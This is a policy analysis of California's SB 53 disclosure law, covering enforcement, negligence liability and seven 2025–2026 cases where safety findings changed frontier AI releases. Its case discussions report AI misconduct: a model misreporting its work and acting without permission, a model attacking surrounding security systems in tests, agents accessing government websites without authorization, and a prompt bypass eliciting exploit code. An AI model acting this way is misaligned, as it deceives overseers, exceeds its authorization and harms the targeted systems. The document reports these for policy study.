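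Private lawsuits give some disclosure laws a credible sanction. Opponents of a project can sue under NEPA, and citizens can sue to enforce the Toxics Release Inventory. Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue over a missing or misleading report.

A disclosure law is much weaker in practice when only one official can enforce it. Bennon and Wilson cite an estimate that environmental groups filed 70% of NEPA cases in the federal trial courts. If only a government lawyer could have sued, agencies would not have faced most of the pressure that made them careful. An attorney general also has a limited budget and many other companies to watch.

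### A transparency report in a negligence case

After an accident, a developer's report could also help an injured person bring a negligence case. That person generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the injury. A risk finding mostly helps to show the failure to take reasonable care.

Suppose a developer publishes a report stating that its model's cyber filters failed in 9% of tests and that a stronger filter is still in development, then launches the model anyway. Six months later, criminals use the model to shut down a hospital's computers, and several patients die. The families could use the report to show that the developer knew about the weakness, could foresee the misuse and had a feasible fix in development. Under the *Carroll Towing* formula, the failed tests would help a court estimate the probability of harm, and the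 unfinished filter would help it estimate the burden of preventing that harm. The hearsay rule usually wouldn't keep the report out of court, because it is the defendant's own statement.

A company's failure to follow its own framework could also serve as evidence against it. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a fatal crash with a speeding police car, the California Supreme Court held that a jury could consider the police department's own safety rules when deciding whether the driver had been careful. Such rules don't settle whether a defendant was careful, but a jury may find it hard to excuse a company that ignored its own precautions.

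In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages against Ford for selling the Pinto without fixing a fuel tank that its own crash tests had shown to be vulnerable in rear-end collisions. The jury had awarded $125 million, which the trial judge reduced. The victims' lawyers had to get the test results from Ford's files. SB 53 requires frontier AI companies to publish at least a summary of their results, and because they must keep redacted information for five years, a court can order them to hand it over.

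The Act doesn't create a negligence claim or remove existing ones. Its opening findings, like New York's, use "due care", a term from negligence law. A plaintiff could quote them, although such findings don't normally create a duty by themselves.

Winning would still be difficult. The developer would blame the criminals and argue that another company's model could have helped them just as much. If an attack cost businesses money without injuring anyone or damaging property, the businesses might recover nothing in negligence. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court denied negligence claims by businesses that lost income after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. The report might also help the developer, for example by showing that outside testers had approved the safeguards. For the worst catastrophes, the damages could exceed everything the company owns.

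A lawsuit can begin only after someone is hurt, so it can affect a release only if the company fears being sued. That fear is most useful in the days before launch, when a company lawyer reads the draft report and finds the sentence about the 9%. The lawyer can ask the engineers to finish the filter before the release, but softening the sentence would be quicker. SB 53 would penalize the softer wording only if it were materially misleading and the Attorney General found out.

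## What delayed or stopped AI releases in 2025 and 2026

Between May 2025 and November 2026, safety concerns changed how or when frontier models reached the public in at least seven known cases. In six, the developer acted on a problem it knew about before release. In the seventh, the US government forced a model offline three days after launch. No known public explanation attributes any of these decisions to a disclosure law.

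| Model | Finding | When it came | Who acted | What changed | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, May 2025) | Possible help for novices with biological weapons | Before release | Anthropic | Stronger safeguards at launch | Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April 2026) | Great skill at finding software flaws | Before release | Anthropic | No general release | Anthropic's own judgment |
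| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic, June 2026) | A way around its safeguards | After release | US government | Suspension, then a new filter | Export controls |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, August 2026) | Critical hacking ability | Before release | OpenAI | Later release, limited cyber features | Preparedness Framework |
| A Muse model (Meta, 2026) | Unspecified safety and security concerns | Before release | Meta | Delay | Unclear |
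| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI, September 2026) | Dishonesty and disregard for limits | Before release, with a launch planned for October | OpenAI | Cancellation | OpenAI's own bar |
| Unnamed models (Anthropic, late 2026) | Weak filters against misuse | Before release | Anthropic | Postponed launches | Anthropic's own standard |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the entry in the last column that comes closest to a disclosure law, because SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow the framework it publishes.

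### Claude Opus 4 and Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 more than seven months before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic's evaluators had found that the model might help novices build biological weapons. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that someone could try to make "something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu", and that Anthropic's modelling suggested this might be possible. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy matched levels of protection to levels of danger, and Opus 4 was the first model launched with the third level of protection.

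So a bad finding changed what Anthropic released, though no American law then required it to publish the finding. But the same launch showed how a company can drop an awkward promise. In 2023 Anthropic had committed to define the fourth level, including the warning signs it would test for, by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the policy in force at the launch gave only high-level thresholds for the fourth level, without the detailed tests. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was outdated and that it had revised the approach in October 2024. The dropped commitment didn't appear in Anthropic's main list of policy changes, but it did appear in a marked-up PDF linked from the same page. If the promise had been in a framework under SB 53, Anthropic would have had to publish a justification for the change, but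 the law wouldn't have prevented the change.

Anthropic placed a more serious restriction on Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. The company considered the model too good at finding vulnerabilities to be safe for general release, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #75*. Two months later, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, which it described as having similar capabilities, with much stronger safeguards. In the month before the launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work.

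The April decision therefore delayed public access by about two months, and Anthropic used part of that time to build better protection. A release condition would aim for much the same result, but in this case Anthropic itself decided when the protection was good enough.

### The order that took Fable 5 offline

Fable 5 came out on June 9, 2026. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

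The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest explanation. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt the model that bypassed its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

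Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including competitors' models, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the exploit. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing they didn't already have. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

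The fix was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days. Fable 5 was available again the next day.

A week into the suspension, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *AI #173* that the problem couldn't be fixed, because a model that can write secure code must also be able to recognize insecure code. He was probably right about the general ability, which the classifier doesn't remove, but targeting one technique was enough to end the suspension.

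This is the only one of the seven cases in which a government stopped a model. The government used export controls, which exist to keep technology away from foreigners, and acted on information from outside researchers that no transparency report would have contained. A longer gap between the report's publication and the model's launch might not have exposed the bypass either, because Amazon's researchers needed the model itself to find it.

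Early access for testers would have been more useful. An executive order of June 2 had created a voluntary programme that lets developers give the government confidential access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners (Internet Governance Project, 2026). After the suspension, Anthropic promised designated officials expanded access to both models and safeguards before broad releases. A similar bypass might then be found before launch, when it is easier to fix.

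### GPT-6 Astra

On the night of August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model. A model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI announced its conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and expanded its testing of the safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that OpenAI would slow development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required.

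More tests removed most of the doubt. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra got a perfect score on a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. In one of its attacks during the new test, Astra used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate expert assessment, it built an attack that could run commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

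On September 1 OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model but said it would release it soon because it judged the safeguards sufficient. In a set of attempts to trick the models into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Other filters were meant to catch some of the requests Astra didn't refuse. OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack surrounding security systems instead of doing an assigned task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

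OpenAI would initially give Astra's advanced cyber features only to a small group of testers. It acknowledged that this would also prevent some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The company said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release "over the past several weeks", but it gave no original launch date, so outsiders cannot tell how far behind schedule the release was.

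Astra is the case in which SB 53 is most likely to have affected a release decision. OpenAI's framework had a rule for Critical models, the Act made following that framework a legal duty in January, and OpenAI appears to have followed the rule in August. Its lawyers also had a recent reason to be careful, since the Midas Project had accused the company of breaking the framework over GPT-5.3-Codex. But OpenAI wrote the rule before SB 53 passed, and it did not mention the Act in either of its posts on Astra. The Hugging Face attack in July could also have been reason enough for caution.

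OpenAI also published the worrying finding more than three weeks before the release, although SB 53 would have let it wait until launch day. The early publication gave customers, officials and critics time to object before launch.

### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that OpenAI had abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October as the successor to Astra. The new model was better at finishing difficult tasks on its own, but internal tests found that it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to go ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

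Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Zeff reports that OpenAI would work on the safety of future models instead, so "cancellation" seems more accurate than "delay", the term used in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

This is the clearest case of a bad finding stopping a release. It also weakens the worry that managers will launch regardless once they have picked a date, since the launch was only days or weeks away. But stopping may have been easier than usual because OpenAI already had Astra to sell and expected more capable models to follow, so it gave up an upgrade rather than its main product.

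SB 53 might well have allowed the launch. A model that overstates what it has done or exceeds its instructions doesn't necessarily pose a catastrophic risk as the Act defines it. OpenAI's assessments of catastrophic risk could have been acceptable even though the model was unreliable in ordinary use.

### Postponed launches at Meta and Anthropic

In September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He mentioned the delay while implying that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. It helped that argument because it suggested that companies would hold back unsafe models without a slowdown. It is hard to give the example much weight without knowing what Meta's tests found or how long the company waited.

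Anthropic's later delays are better documented. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, its chief executive wrote that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models and pushed back some launches. He wrote that its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" the company thought more capable models required. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes this passage. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* points out that Anthropic had still released other models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable.

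Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. A transparency report is due only at release, which would be too late to influence this kind of decision.

Amodei's essay links to a site about SB 53 when discussing risk assessment rules for commercial models, but the quoted explanation for the postponed launches mentions only the classifiers.

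### Pauses in training

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, by six weeks, from November to January. This decision was separate from its postponed launches, but some news coverage confused the two. CyberScoop's headline and opening, for example, describe a six-week delay in releasing the latest model. Amodei said no security incident prompted the move, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company used the time to move more than 100 additional employees to safety projects.

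OpenAI's training pauses, by contrast, followed incidents. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also paused the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and it held back a larger training run until August 28. In September it paused training of its most advanced models again, after disclosing that its agents had accessed government websites without authorization. By then, Anthropic had also paused some training, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

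OpenAI also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the Hugging Face attack, according to Fortune (2026). There is no public evidence that OpenAI had planned to release the model, so the deactivation can't count as a cancelled launch.

These pauses probably postponed later releases, but nobody who paused had to decide whether to sell a finished model. The pauses are closer to the review the judges wanted in *Calvert Cliffs*, which takes place before the builder has spent most of the money. Under Amodei's November proposals, a company would have to assess a model's risks before starting to train it or use it internally, and regulators could block either step.

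OpenAI said its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Anthropic's shares, however, rose 15.9% on the day it announced the pretraining delay. One day's price is weak evidence, but it suggests investors didn't see a six-week delay as a disaster.

### Releases that went ahead

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025, weeks before it published a safety report. A large developer that did this in California today with a model above SB 53's computing threshold would break the law's publication rule.

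No comparable case under SB 53 has become public since the law took effect in January 2026. Large developers may now finish their reports on time, or perhaps nobody has checked carefully, especially for the many updated versions that developers release. If a launch ever waited a few days for its report, the law would have delayed a release, but only to complete the paperwork.

Models that companies released with a known concern on record are easier to find. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex after classifying it as a High cyber risk, and planned to release Astra after classifying it as Critical. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it noted that making any model completely resistant to bypasses was probably impossible, and it expected people to find some.

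None of this proves that the companies were reckless, since both added safeguards and explained why they thought the remaining risk was acceptable. But SB 53 requires little more than such an explanation, and a much worse one would still comply. ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing advanced models despite public calls to slow down.

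### Why the cases can't settle the question

Companies mostly choose which of these decisions to announce. If managers abandon a model after a bad test, they don't have to publish a transparency report, because there is no release. If a company lawyer persuades engineers to finish a filter before launch, the public sees only an ordinary launch. Supporters of SB 53 expect the law to work in this second way, so most of its effect could be missing from the known cases.

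They could equally miss its failures, because a manager who overrules a warning has no reason to publicize it. The companies' public accounts are therefore likely to overrepresent cases that make them look good, and California's summaries of internal-use risks can't be used to correct this because they are confidential.

One of the seven cases happened before SB 53 took effect and six in the eleven months after, but the law may not explain the increase. Models also became much better at hacking during that period, which would have produced more bad findings under any law. The July attack on Hugging Face then made the danger much harder to dismiss. A fair test would compare these companies with similar ones that the Act doesn't cover, but the Act covers all the leading American developers.

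A release decision often has several causes. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra a week after pausing training over its agents' behaviour, and the news came out the day before technology executives were due to meet President Trump. Beaumont notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already joined calls for a slowdown. California's attorney general subpoenaed the company the same month. OpenAI might have cancelled the model because of the test results alone, or it might have launched a similar model under less outside pressure.

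Competition for staff may be another cause. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practices drew them to Anthropic. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practices. He gives no figures, and the story is flattering to Anthropic. If he is right, publicity about safety can change what companies do even where no law requires it.

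A company may also respond to a law without mentioning it. OpenAI said its own framework required the precautions on Astra, but SB 53 can penalize the company for ignoring that framework. Its lawyers might prefer not to name SB 53, since a statement that the law required a halt could be used against the company the next time it wanted to launch. OpenAI's silence about SB 53 is therefore only weak evidence that the law had no influence.

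Opus 4 is slightly better evidence that companies would act without the law, because Anthropic added strong safeguards under a voluntary policy before any such law existed. But New York's legislature was then considering its ban on unsafe releases, which it passed the following month, and a company that expects regulation has a reason to look responsible.

In November OpenAI said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, even though SB 53 had required large developers to publish their frameworks since January. The requirement was meant partly to keep careful companies from losing out to careless ones, so OpenAI's complaint suggests that disclosure has not yet done everything its supporters hoped. OpenAI was arguing for common industry standards at the time, which gave it a reason to stress the problem. Still, if competitors can't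 learn from a published framework what would stop a launch, the public probably can't either.

Internal records would be much better evidence than public statements. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack may make some of OpenAI's records public, including messages from the weeks when it was also deciding what to do about Astra. An email in which a lawyer warned managers that launching on schedule would violate SB 53, for example, would be stronger evidence of the law's influence than all seven public explanations.
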